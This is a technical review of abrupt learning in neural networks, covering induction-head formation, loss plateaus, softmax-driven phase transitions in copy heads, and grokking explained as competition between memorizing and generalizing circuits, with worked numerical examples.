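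Once the output parameter has grown, the second layer gets a useful gradient. The untrained first layer already passes a little information about each item to its label, which is enough for the second layer to start learning to match. This signal is weaker, with a gradient inversely proportional to the square of the number of pairs. Once the second layer has learned to match, the first layer gets a strong gradient and quickly learns to attend to the previous item.

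The network therefore learns the circuit's first step last. Muşat and colleagues proved this order under some further assumptions, including that the required label always belongs to the last pair. They also proved that the total learning time grows with the square of the number of pairs, so doubling the context length makes learning take about four times as long. They found the same growth rate in their experiments. The growth is quadratic because each of the two attention layers starts by spreading its attention across the whole context.

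This account includes both a gradual process and a new mechanism that forms at the drop. The three parameters grow from zero, and as each one grows, it strengthens the gradient on the next. The last parameter then rises quickly and completes the induction head. Muşat and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.5 to mark when a parameter has emerged. The cutoff is only for measuring times, and the fast rise would happen without it.

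Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, prove that a similar pattern occurs in a single layer with several softmax heads. The model sees examples from several linear regression tasks at once and predicts the answer for a new input. Training has three phases. During a warm-up, the loss falls slowly while each head gradually develops a preference for one task. Around a particular time, the loss drops and each head rapidly concentrates on its own task. The weights then settle at their final values.

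The proof requires the starting weights to be suitably aligned with the structure of the data. In the paper's simulation with three heads and three tasks, the starting weights determined which head would specialize in which task. The specialization that appears during the drop was therefore predictable before the loss fell.

### Progress during the plateau

The theory suggests that a network should change internally while its loss is still flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for such changes in a one-layer transformer with a single head. The transformer's task was to read 16 numbers, copy the first, and then, for each later number, output the sum of that number and the one before it, modulo 17.

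The head used linear attention, which skips the softmax and uses the scores directly as weights. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of total attention that went to the numbers needed for each sum, using the absolute value of negative weights. This share rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over training, more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely moved, but the share rose noticeably.

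Other signs of progress appeared in the same period. Early in training, the network copied the first number correctly but tended to repeat a single number in the remaining positions. Its internal representations of those positions were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Both the repetition and the similarity declined before the loss dropped.

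Gopalani and Hu's interventions suggest that attention also affected how quickly the network learned, even though a gradual rise in attention followed by an abrupt fall in loss looks like thresholded readout. The network learned sooner when they multiplied the attention weights on the right positions by 10 from the start of training, and it stayed on the plateau longer when they multiplied them by 0.2 or 0.5. When they fixed the attention pattern at its final form and trained the later layers from scratch, those layers learned much faster and without a significant plateau. Fixing the MLP or the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) at their final values did not have that effect.

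The multiplicative model predicts this if attention is the slowest component. Supplying the slow component removes the plateau, whereas supplying a fast one saves little time. The model does not explain why the right attention pattern takes so long to learn, and neither do Gopalani and Hu.

A good attention pattern alone is not always enough. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a small version of BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden parts of its input, to complete 7-by-7 matrices. The matrices had rank two, so the visible entries carried information about the missing ones. At step 4,000 of 50,000, the network copied the visible entries and put values near zero for the missing ones. The loss dropped suddenly at about step 15,000.

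At step 4,000, forcing every head to attend evenly left the squared error on the missing entries at 0.224. Replacing the heads' query, key and value weights with those from the end of training didn't help either, leaving the error at 0.225. In the finished network, the error was 0.013, and forcing the heads to attend evenly raised it to 0.218. The finished network therefore needed trained attention, but the rest of the network at step 4,000 couldn't use it.

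This failure is compatible with the successful transplants in Pythia. Those were between neighbouring snapshots, when the other layers may already have been nearly ready. In the matrix experiment, the donor and recipient were 46,000 steps apart, and the other layers had changed too. A successful transplant shows that a component was the last one missing, but not that the network learned everything else without a jump.

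### Small softmax gradients and the sharpness of the drop

Hoffmann and colleagues give softmax a more direct role. They trained vision transformers on pictures made of two digits and two items of clothing. The network had to classify one item of clothing if the digits matched and the other item if they differed. It received feedback only on the final answer. The networks learned to classify clothing but chose between the items at random, often for hundreds of passes through the data. Some then suddenly learned to compare the digits, and the researchers called these jumps Eureka-moments.

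Networks that had not made the jump represented the digits internally but failed to combine them. Most attention weights were small, and the digits received weak, nearly uniform attention. In the first layer, the gradients on the query and key weights, which determine the attention scores, were roughly 3 to 10 times smaller than those on the value weights, which determine what a head passes on. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that too little gradient passed through the softmax for the network to redirect its attention.

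They tested this by making the softmax more sensitive to small differences between scores. One method was to lower its temperature. Another, called NormSoftmax, divides the scores by their actual standard deviation when that is small, instead of by a fixed number. A third enlarged the gradients directly. They ran each version ten times:

| Method | Runs with a jump | Average pass at which it came |
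|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 7 of 10 | 207 |
| Rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 |
| Lower temperature | 10 of 10 | 67 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 |

In a harder version of the task, digits and clothing could swap places. NormSoftmax at the standard temperature succeeded in three of four runs. Rescaling the whole gradient, which had been enough on the original task, failed in every run, so the gradient's total size was not the only problem. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the failure to an imbalance within the gradient, because the gradient was larger for the clothing than for the digits.

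These results are good evidence that softmax lengthened the plateau, but weaker evidence that it made the drop sharp. If the gradients were too small by a constant factor throughout training, the plateau and the drop would both take longer by that factor. Small gradients can explain a sharp drop only if they grow as the network learns. The slope a(1 − a) does grow this way, but shortening the plateau doesn't test whether that growth caused the drop.

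In the single-head model with the loss 1 − a, halving the temperature makes everything four times faster, because the softmax is twice as sensitive to the score and the score also receives twice the gradient. The wait shrinks from 1,000 units to 250, and the rise from 27 to 6.6. Apart from this speedup, the curve has exactly the same shape. Hoffmann and colleagues report the average time of the jump, which would fall whether softmax caused the sharpness or only the delay.

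Removing the softmax from the attention head better tests whether a sudden drop requires it. Gopalani and Hu chose linear attention partly to rule out vanishing softmax gradients as a contributing cause. The plateau and sudden drop still appeared, and softmax attention produced similar behaviour. The gradients that Hoffmann and colleagues measured may well explain much of the delay in their networks, but sudden learning does not require softmax attention. Linear attention still multiplies the query, key, value and output matrices together, so the gradient on each depends on how far the others have developed.

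## Whether softmax produces a true jump or only a steep rise

The attention weights in the previous sections rose quickly, but they passed through every intermediate value. A true jump skips some of those values. Gradient flow in a finite network can't produce one over training time, because the network's parameters change continuously and the attention pattern is a continuous function of them. A jump can still occur as some other condition varies, such as the amount of training data. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives such a jump for a copy head, which attends to the previous token, and shows that the jump depends on softmax.

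### Landscapes with one minimum or several

Physicists summarize the state of a large system with an *order parameter*, a low-dimensional quantity such as the magnetization of a piece of iron. They assign each value of the order parameter a height, with more probable values lower, so the most probable value is the lowest point of this landscape. A control parameter, such as temperature, changes the landscape's shape.

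Take an order parameter m, a control parameter r, and the height

F = ½rm² + ¼m⁴

While r is positive, the only minimum is at m = 0. When r falls below zero, that point becomes a peak and two minima move away from it, at m = ±√(−r). At r = −0.0001 they are at ±0.01, and at r = −0.01 they are at ±0.1. This is a *second-order transition*, because the order parameter m changes continuously, although its graph has a sharp corner at r = 0.

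Now take a landscape with a different shape:

F = ½rm² − m⁴ + ½m⁶

At r = 1 this equals ½m²(1 − m²)², which has equally deep minima at 0 and ±1. As r falls past 1, the outer minima become lower than the one at 0, so the preferred value of m jumps from 0 to about 1 in size. This jump makes the transition *first-order*. The minimum at 0 does not disappear until r reaches 0, so a system could stay there for a while after r falls below 1.

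A *crossover* is a rapid but smooth change. Adding a small constant push to the first landscape, in the form of a term −0.001m, turns its second-order transition into one:

| r | m without the push | m with the push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| −0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the push, m still grows quickly around r = 0, but the corner is gone.

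Strictly speaking, first-order and second-order transitions exist only in the limit of an infinitely large system. The probability of a state is proportional to exp(−ΛF), where Λ grows with the size of the system. At finite Λ, the system spends some time away from the lowest point of F, which blurs jumps and corners. This blur shrinks as Λ grows, but a crossover stays smooth even in the limit.

### The copy task and its landscape

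In Lavie and colleagues' main experiments, a network reads 25 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of five. At each position it has to output the token from the previous position, except at the first, where it has to output the last token in the sequence. The network has one layer with a single attention head, followed by an output matrix. To solve the task, the head has to attend to the previous position.

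They start from a Gaussian probability distribution over the network's weights, the prior, in which small weights are more probable. Updating the prior on P training sequences gives the posterior, which is the probability of each setting of the weights given the data. Many settings produce the same attention pattern, and the pattern's probability is the sum of theirs. The height of the landscape is the negative logarithm of that sum. The prior makes weak attention scores more probable, while the data make patterns that predict the right tokens more probable, and the effect of the data grows with P.

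An attention pattern over 25 positions has 625 entries, but Lavie and colleagues reduced it to two order parameters because all tokens and positions are equivalent in the task. One measures uniform attention, which carries information only about how often each token occurs in the sequence. The other, m, measures copying. With softmax, the attention weights of each position sum to one, so m also determines the amount of uniform attention. The weight on the previous token is (1 + 4.8m)/25, which rises from 4 percent at m = 0 to 100 percent at m = 5.

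With the paper's settings, the softmax landscape is a large constant times

F(m) = ln²[(1 + 5m)/(1 − m/5)] − (P/37.5) · (m + 1/5)² / (m² + 1 + 150/P)

This form omits small corrections for finite sequence length. It also sets the constants for the typical size of the weights to 1, which reproduces the paper's predictions for linear attention.

The first term is a penalty roughly equal to the square of the score advantage, the amount by which the previous token's score exceeds the others. The second term is the benefit of fitting the data, which depends on the attention weight that the output layer receives. When the advantage is small, the softmax is nearly flat, so increasing the advantage soon adds more penalty than benefit, and the landscape has a minimum close to uniform attention. When the advantage is larger, the softmax is steeper. With enough data, the benefit then grows faster than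 the penalty over part of the range, which creates a second minimum with more copying.

Finding the lowest point of this formula for different amounts of data gives the following values:

| Training sequences | Score advantage of the previous token | Its attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.2% |
| 200 | 0.15 | 4.6% |
| Just under 280 | 0.35 | 5.6% |
| Just over 280 | 1.7 | 19% |
| 400 | 2.2 | 27% |
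| 800 | 2.6 | 36% |

At about 280 sequences the two minima are equally deep, and the preferred attention weight jumps from 5.6 to 19 percent, which is a first-order transition. Lavie and colleagues place the transition at about 300, and their simpler approximation for long sequences gives 252. The jump is smaller than one might expect from the phrase "emergence of a copy head", and the head then continues to sharpen smoothly as the data grows.

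The constant in front of F is 375 in these experiments, half the product of the sequence length, 25, and the factor of 30 by which Lavie and colleagues reduce the noise and the variance of the weights. At this value, one additional training sequence near the transition changes the relative probability of the two minima by a factor of about 100, so the probability of the copying state rises from 10 to 90 percent over about one sequence. With a constant a tenth as large, the rise would take about ten sequences. In a finite system, then, even a first-order transition gives an S-shaped curve for the average, but the rise becomes arbitrarily steep as the constant grows.

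### Linear attention takes a different route

Replacing softmax with linear attention produces two changes instead of one. With little data, the minimum is at zero attention. The landscape is symmetric because reversing the sign of every attention weight and of the output matrix leaves the network's output unchanged. With more data, the minimum at zero becomes unstable and uniform attention grows continuously from it, a second-order transition like the one in the first example above. This stage doesn't occur with softmax, because an untrained softmax head already attends uniformly.

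Copying develops later, through a crossover. Uniform attention is already present by then and acts on copying like the small push in the table of r and m. Lavie and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of two coupled order parameters. Each could have its own second-order transition if they were uncoupled, but the coupling means the second is already slightly above zero at the point where its transition would have occurred, so it grows quickly but without a corner.

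The theory predicts the first transition at about 23 training sequences and the crossover at about 322. In the experiments, the crossover was visible beyond about 400 sequences, where uniform attention declined while copying grew. Lavie and colleagues describe the first transition in the experiments as occurring at about 100 sequences, and do not explain why this differs from the prediction. An appendix gives about 20 sequences as the point where attention leaves zero, which agrees with the theory. They tested 20, 60 and 100 sequences in this range, so the figure of 100 may refer to the size at which uniform attention was already well established.

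The theory also predicts how the data requirements grow with the sequence length L and the vocabulary size V, if the noise grows in proportion to L:

| Change | Approximate growth for long sequences |
|---|---|
| Linear attention, uniform attention appears | V² |
| Linear attention, copying appears | L^1.5 · V^0.5 |
| Softmax attention, copying appears | L · ln² L |

For long sequences, softmax needs less data than linear attention to learn to copy. Increasing the length from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the data requirement by about 32 with linear attention and by about 18 with softmax. At the lengths in the main experiments, the two requirements grow at about the same rate, and going from 25 to 100 tokens multiplies both by about eight. At any length, quadrupling the vocabulary size V doubles the data that linear attention needs for copying, while the leading term for softmax does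 not depend on V.

### How closely the experiments test the jump

Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks from scratch for each amount of data, first with the Adam optimizer and then with Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise. If Langevin dynamics runs for long enough, it samples weights from the posterior, which is the distribution that the theory describes. Adam doesn't add this noise, but gradient flow with a penalty on large weights corresponds to the limit where a constant in the theory becomes large.

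Results from both methods closely matched the predicted order parameters. Uniform attention and copying together accounted for essentially the whole attention pattern at every data size in the softmax networks and in the linear networks trained with Adam. In the linear networks with Langevin sampling, other patterns appeared during the crossover, but the two order parameters still captured over 80 percent of the attention pattern. The predicted boundaries also matched maps of the loss for other sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes.

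The Langevin runs started from the solutions that Adam had found, so the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Near the softmax transition, the formula gives the pattern at the top of the barrier between the minima a probability more than a billion times lower than that of the patterns on either side. A run that started in one minimum would be unlikely to cross to the other in the time available, so the sampling could have preserved whichever solution Adam had found.

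Some of the linear networks got stuck in a solution with a higher loss. For the Adam results, Lavie and colleagues excluded those runs because of their loss, regardless of whether the order parameters fitted the theory. All the softmax runs reached the lowest minimum, but few of the tested sizes were close to the transition, where the landscape has two minima. The nearest were 250, 275 and 300. According to the formula, the minimum near uniform attention is still the lowest at 275 and has almost disappeared by 300, so the sizes at which a network could get stuck there lie almost entirely between those two.

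Because there are no measurements between 275 and 300 sequences, a continuous curve that rises steeply in that gap could also fit the data. The case for a true jump therefore depends on the theory, which predicts two separate minima and agrees with the measurements on both sides of the gap. A more direct test would be to train networks on 285 or 290 sequences, starting some from random weights and others from a copying solution, and see whether the two groups settle in different minima.

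### What a change of variable can and cannot do

Softmax can make a gradual change in a score look steep. The theory also resolves whether the jump in copying is another effect of plotting the weight instead of the score, which the earlier sections left open.

The paper gives a formula that links the order parameters for copying before and after softmax. In terms of the score advantage s and the attention weight a, it is

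s = ln[(L − 1)a / (1 − a)]

This is the log-odds relation from the section on growing scores, with L − 1 competing positions. For a fixed L it is continuous and strictly increasing, so each score corresponds to exactly one weight. As the amount of data increases, the weight therefore jumps exactly when the score jumps. In the softmax table, the gap between scores of 0.35 and 1.7 corresponds to a gap between weights of 5.6 and 19 percent.

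Plotting a different variable can therefore make a curve steeper or flatter, but it cannot create or remove a jump if the conversion between the variables is continuous and invertible. Such a conversion can shrink a jump so much that a coarse measurement would miss it. A pass mark can create a jump because it is not continuous.

Softmax therefore produced the jump by changing the landscape, not by relabelling the axis. In the linear model, the preferred copying score grows continuously with the amount of data, and passing that score through a softmax afterwards would give another continuous curve. In the softmax model, a second minimum appears because the prior penalizes the score itself, while the fit to the data improves with the attention weight that softmax computes from that score.

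The argument needs two qualifications. The first is that changing the variable can move the peak of a probability density. A density measures probability per unit of a variable, and changing the variable stretches some regions and compresses others. Lavie and colleagues include a correction for this and then drop it, because it doesn't grow with the size of the system. With their settings, the correction would shift the softmax transition by only about a quarter of one training sequence.

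The second qualification is that the change of variable has to stay the same as the system grows. In the earlier calculation with N competing positions, the midpoint of the rise was at a score of ln N, but the width did not depend on N. If the score is measured in units of ln N, the rise narrows as N increases and becomes a step in the limit. So a family of smooth readouts can approach a jump if the readout changes with N. The jump in the copy task doesn't depend on this, because it becomes sharper as the scaling factor grows even with the sequence length fixed at 25 and the softmax formula unchanged.

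### From the amount of data to training time

The transition in the copy task is a difference between networks trained on different amounts of data, and it does not describe how a single network changes during training. With 400 sequences, for example, the softmax formula has only one minimum, so the head's attention can move there gradually, without a jump. The landscape does not predict how fast it moves, because training follows the gradient in the space of weights, not the slope of F.

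This also explains why the linear results don't conflict with those of Gopalani and Hu, whose network with linear attention had a plateau and then a sudden drop during training. The preferred solution can change smoothly with the amount of data even if each network takes a long time to start moving towards its own solution.

Lavie and colleagues gave the copy head a label at every position, whereas a language model has to learn copying from its usefulness to a later layer. They propose a two-layer transformer as the next step, since adding the induction head that uses the copies might change the kind of transition. The theory also assumes a very wide network, strong regularization and tokens that occur independently and equally often. Their claim that no warning sign precedes copying under softmax depends on this same setting.

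Results about training time often give a timescale. Muşat and colleagues, for example, proved that the training time for induction heads grows quadratically with context length. Lavie and colleagues point out that we cannot use such a result to distinguish a transition from a crossover, because both can have a well-defined timescale.

Suppose that in each of two models the attention weight reaches 50 percent after L² steps. In the first, the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 0.4L² steps, and in the second it takes 4L steps:

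| Context length | Steps until the weight is 50% | Rise in the first model | Rise in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 4,000 |

Both models have the same quadratic timescale. In the first, the rise lasts 40 percent as long as the time before the midpoint, regardless of context length. In the second, this share falls from 4 to 0.4 percent as the context grows, and the curve approaches a jump when time is divided by L². Telling the two apart requires measuring both when the change happens and how long it takes, in systems of several sizes.

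*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports a phase transition in one model with 3.6 million parameters, which learned to write Shakespeare-like text character by character. Several measures, including average word length and the number of correctly spelled words, changed at about the same point in training. This agreement is a good reason to think that something changed in the model's output at that point. But a crossover, which is steep but smooth, could produce the same agreement, and testing whether the change becomes sharper with model size would require models of other sizes.

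## Competition between circuits

The parts of an induction head help each other form. In grokking, by contrast, a circuit that generalizes develops alongside a competing circuit that has already memorized the training examples. Test accuracy depends on the balance between the two, so it can jump even if neither circuit changes abruptly.

Circuits can compete in at least two ways. In the first, both add to the same logits without affecting each other's growth, and the network's answer changes when one circuit's contribution overtakes the other's. In the second, the circuits share a limited resource, so the growth of one weakens the other. That resource might be the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the network's weights. Many training methods limit the norm through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

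### Two circuits adding to the same logits

Suppose a memorizing circuit favors a wrong answer by an average of 5 logits across test examples, and a generalizing circuit adds 0.01 logits per step to the right answer. On the average example, the two answers are level at step 500. If the wrong answer's initial lead is normally distributed across examples with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, test accuracy changes as follows. The last column gives the loss on the average example, counting only one wrong answer.

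| Step | Average margin of the right answer | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.0 | 0% | 5.01 |
| 250 | −2.5 | 0% | 2.58 |
| 460 | −0.4 | 2% | 0.91 |
| 480 | −0.2 | 16% | 0.80 |
| 520 | 0.2 | 84% | 0.60 |
| 540 | 0.4 | 98% | 0.51 |
| 750 | 2.5 | 100% | 0.08 |

Accuracy goes from 16 to 84 percent in 40 steps, although neither circuit changes pace. The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 51 steps after a wait of 474, or about 11 percent as long as the wait. The figure was 93 percent for a single softmax over a thousand positions with a steadily growing score. A race between circuits can therefore produce a much sharper jump than one attention head if the examples are similar. If the examples varied more, with a standard deviation of 1, the rise would take 256 steps after a wait of 372.

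This is thresholded readout, where the threshold is the comparison between logits that selects the answer. Both circuits favour the right answer on training examples, so training accuracy stays at 100 percent and cannot be used to track the competition between them.

Test loss does show the gradual progress, falling from the first step. By step 460 it has dropped by more than four-fifths, while accuracy is only 2 percent. If a real network's test loss stays flat and then drops when accuracy jumps, one circuit overcoming another's fixed lead at a constant pace cannot be the whole explanation.

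### The circuit for modular addition

Nanda and colleagues could track the two circuits separately because they had worked out how their network adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, with 113 equal steps to a full turn, so that adding angles gives the remainder automatically. The embeddings contain the sines and cosines of the angles for the two inputs, a and b. The attention heads and the MLP combine them, using the trigonometric identities for sums, into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. The output layer then gives each candidate answer c a logit proportional to

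cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is largest when c is correct. The whole number k is a frequency, and it sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 99.8 percent as much as the right one. The network uses five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores well on one of them tends to score badly on others.

A weighted sum of those five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent.

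They turned these removals into two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits, so it measures how well the generalizing circuit does alone. Excluded loss is the training loss when only those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network does without that circuit. The network saw all its training data at every step, so each step was one pass through the data.

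| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat | Falls smoothly |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly | Falls sharply |

For 8,000 steps, the network relied more and more on the generalizing circuit for examples it had already memorized, with no sign of this in the training or test loss. This is strong evidence that the circuit did not form at the jump. It also rules out the simple race, in which test loss would have fallen throughout those steps. On test examples, the memorizing circuit's wrong answers must have outweighed the generalizing circuit's output by enough to hide its progress.

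Researchers can calculate both measures only after training, because they need the finished network to identify the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues add that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

### Whether removing memorization is a reorganization

The generalizing circuit had largely formed before the jump, so the case for reorganization depends on whether the circuit took over during the jump. Two internal measurements suggest that it did. During cleanup, the sum of squared weights fell sharply, and the weights became concentrated on a few frequencies. Neither measurement uses the logits or a pass mark, so the choice of test cannot have made these changes look fast.

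Ordinary weight decay can explain how quickly memorization is removed. With the settings that Nanda and colleagues used, it multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, so a weight that the gradient no longer maintains halves about every 693 steps. The logit of a memorized answer shrinks faster because it depends on weights from several layers multiplied together. If three such layers decay freely for 1,000 steps, the logit falls to 5 percent of its value, and a lead of 5 becomes 0.25. The cleanup phase lasted 4,600 steps, which is more than long enough.

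Weight decay doesn't remove the memorizing circuit earlier because the gradient keeps rebuilding it as long as it helps lower the training loss. Once the generalizing circuit makes the right answers nearly certain, that gradient becomes weak. Through this feedback, gradual growth in the generalizing circuit can set off a much faster decline in the memorizing circuit. Cleanup is therefore a reorganization in which one circuit replaces the other, triggered by gradual growth.

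Measurements by Varma, Shah and colleagues in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) support this reading. The team trained a similar transformer on the same task and split its logits into a part that follows the cosine pattern and a remainder, which they attributed to memorization. By about step 1,500, the cosine part contributed more to the correct logit than the remainder did, but test loss began to fall only at step 3,500. After step 4,000, test loss kept falling even as the cosine part shrank, which a race between circuits cannot explain. More likely, the loss fell because wrong answers left over from memorization were disappearing.

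The delay of 2,000 steps is less informative. Varma and colleagues warn that their division tends to overestimate the generalizing circuit, so that circuit may have overtaken the memorizing one later than step 1,500. The division also tracks only the correct logit, but the loss depends on how far that logit exceeds the wrong ones.

The generalizing circuit may also have begun to develop at a different rate. In the experiment by Nanda and colleagues, restricted loss, which leaves out most of the memorizing circuit's output, has an inflection point where the jump begins. If the memorizing circuit had only been hiding the generalizing circuit's progress, removing it would not by itself produce that inflection point.

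### A small group of units that speeds up

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, saw a more abrupt change inside a simpler network, which had one layer of 1,000 ReLU units. Given 40 bits, it had to output whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. It had to learn which three from 1,000 examples.

Merrill and colleagues ranked the units by the size of their incoming weights and looked for the smallest group of top-ranked units that reproduced all the network's predictions. This group became orders of magnitude smaller when test accuracy jumped. By the end, it contained six units in three of the runs and eight in the other two. They show how to construct a solution by hand with either number of units, and they suggest that the networks found something similar.

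The size of the group is weak evidence of sudden change, because requiring perfect agreement sets a threshold, and gradual change could make the size jump when it crosses that threshold. The weight norms are better evidence. Until shortly before the jump, the units that would make up the final group had about the same average norm as the others. Their norms then grew rapidly, while those of most other units slowly decayed. Selecting units by their final norm guarantees that they grew at some point, but not that they grew just before the jump.

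So the winning circuit's growth in this network accelerated. Feedback between the layers could produce that acceleration with or without a competing circuit, because a unit's incoming and outgoing weights multiply each other. Merrill and colleagues cite the remaining units' lower agreement with the full network after the jump as evidence of competition. But that agreement would have fallen even if those units had not changed, because the full network's answers had changed.

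Merrill and colleagues also found that the earlier solution is not purely memorization. In a separate experiment on modular addition, a transformer's accuracy before the jump matched the share of test pairs it could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling the result. The early circuit is already right on those pairs, so the generalizing circuit has no lead to overcome. Leads can therefore vary much more in a real network than in the race calculation.

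### A budget of weight norm

Varma and colleagues explain grokking through *efficiency*. They call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces equally large logits with a smaller weight norm. In their account, the network first learns a memorizing circuit because it is faster to learn, and weight decay later favours a generalizing circuit because it is more efficient.

They checked these conditions in a small simulation, in which each circuit is a fixed table of answers with an adjustable strength. Grokking appeared when the generalizing circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. When the generalizing circuit was less efficient, test loss never fell. When both circuits learned equally fast, test loss fell immediately.

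Efficiency should also depend on the amount of data, because a memorizing circuit needs more weight norm for every additional example, while a circuit that has learned the rule does not. Varma and colleagues tested this with networks that should contain only one kind of circuit. They trained the memorizing networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. They trained the generalizing networks on large datasets and kept those in which over 95 percent of the logits' norm followed the cosine pattern. For logits of a given size, the weight norm rose with the number of training examples in the memorizing networks and stayed about constant in the generalizing ones.

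At some critical dataset size, then, the two circuits are equally efficient. Their theory allows either a jump or a gradual change at this point. Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its logits by c^κ. In a simple ReLU network, κ is the number of layers. Let r be the weight norm that the memorizing circuit needs at unit strength, divided by the norm that the generalizing circuit needs. If κ is less than 2, the best solution divides the strength between the circuits in the ratio

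generalizing : memorizing = r^(2κ/(2 − κ)) : 1

If κ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit gets everything. The table gives the generalizing circuit's share of the total strength:

| κ | r = 0.9 | r = 1.1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 80% |
| 1.2 (used in the simulation) | 42% | 57% | 89% |
| 1.8 | 13% | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 or more | 0% | 100% | 100% |

As the dataset grows, r rises through 1. The generalizing circuit's share changes smoothly when κ is small, more steeply as κ approaches 2, and in a jump at 2. For κ above 2, a solution with only one circuit is a local minimum even if the other circuit is more efficient, because introducing a small amount of the other circuit adds more weight norm than it removes. A network could then remain stuck with the less efficient circuit. The formula has no such local minimum for κ below 2.

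The formula comes from a simpler kind of network than a transformer, so it only suggests that a transformer, which multiplies several layers of weights, might show a jump. Varma and colleagues say that their theory doesn't determine which case applies. They looked for mixtures by training 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples of modular addition, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six networks ended with intermediate test accuracy long after they had fitted the training data, a result the researchers call *semi-grokking*.

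Some of these mixtures may have been temporary. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55 percent after 8 million steps, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100 percent. Varma and colleagues suspect that such networks find several generalizing circuits in turn, each more efficient but slower to learn than the last. They also expect that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalized fully with more training.

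### Ungrokking and hysteresis

If generalization depends on the circuits' relative efficiency, reducing the data should reverse it. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued training them on a small subset. With a small enough subset, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100 percent. They call this *ungrokking*. As they had predicted, the strength of weight decay hardly affected the dataset size at which this happened, because weight decay penalizes both circuits at the same rate.

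A reversible threshold would also produce ungrokking, so ungrokking alone does not demonstrate *hysteresis*, in which the state depends on the direction from which the threshold is approached. An experiment would have to show that networks with the same amount of data end in different states depending on where they started.

There is some evidence that a network's training history affects its final performance. A network that started from random weights needed around 2,000 examples to reach about 70 percent test accuracy, while networks that had already generalized stayed at about that level with only 800 to 1,000. The networks that started from the generalizing solution also finished with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. The experiments don't show whether these differences would last with longer training.

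This doesn't show that a barrier separates two stable solutions. Grokking takes much longer as the dataset shrinks, so the networks that started from random weights may not have finished learning. They may also have found different generalizing circuits from those that networks find with the full dataset. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

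The ungrokking runs look more like a crossover than a first-order transition. As the dataset size varied, the ratio between the two circuits' contributions to the correct logit changed smoothly over six orders of magnitude. Test accuracy also changed smoothly, and some runs settled at intermediate values. In the formula, this corresponds to κ below 2, where the network has only one best mixture for each dataset and any hysteresis should fade with enough training.

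Slow settling is a recognized alternative to a phase transition as an explanation for grokking. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), which sorts studies of grokking by the kind of transition they claim, lists one that explains it as "computational glass relaxation". The term compares grokking to the behavior of glass, which can take so long to reach equilibrium that it seems to have stopped changing.

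A direct test would be to train networks from both starting points on the same subset for progressively longer. If their accuracies converged, the apparent hysteresis would be slow settling. If the gap stopped shrinking, that would suggest a barrier.

### Which solution is preferred, and when the network reaches it

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) separate which solution is statistically preferred from when training reaches it. They measure preference with the local learning coefficient, λ. Around a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. A smaller λ means more of the nearby settings are almost as good.

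In Bayesian theory, if two solutions fit n examples equally well, the one with the smaller learning coefficient, λ, is more probable by a factor of about n raised to the difference in λ. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, that factor is a million. But n is fixed during grokking, so this factor does not explain the timing.

Cullen and colleagues therefore estimated λ while training two-layer networks to add modulo 53. Averaged over 100 runs, λ rose to a peak, then fell while test accuracy increased sharply and training accuracy barely changed. They interpret the fall as a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler generalizing one. The estimate uses only training data, so it does not directly measure test performance. λ kept falling after test accuracy levelled off, so the internal simplification lasted longer than the change in behaviour.

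Their formulas support this interpretation less clearly than the measurements do. For 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorization and about 80,900 for a typical generalizing solution, but the interpretation requires generalization to have the lower λ. The figures are not directly comparable, since those for memorization treat the first layer as frozen. Cullen and colleagues also note that λ would be lower if the generalizing solution effectively used fewer units. It would have to use fewer than about 344 for its λ to fall below the upper figure for memorization. Yet in their experiments, the final λ increased in proportion to the number of hidden units, which suggests that wider networks do use the additional units.

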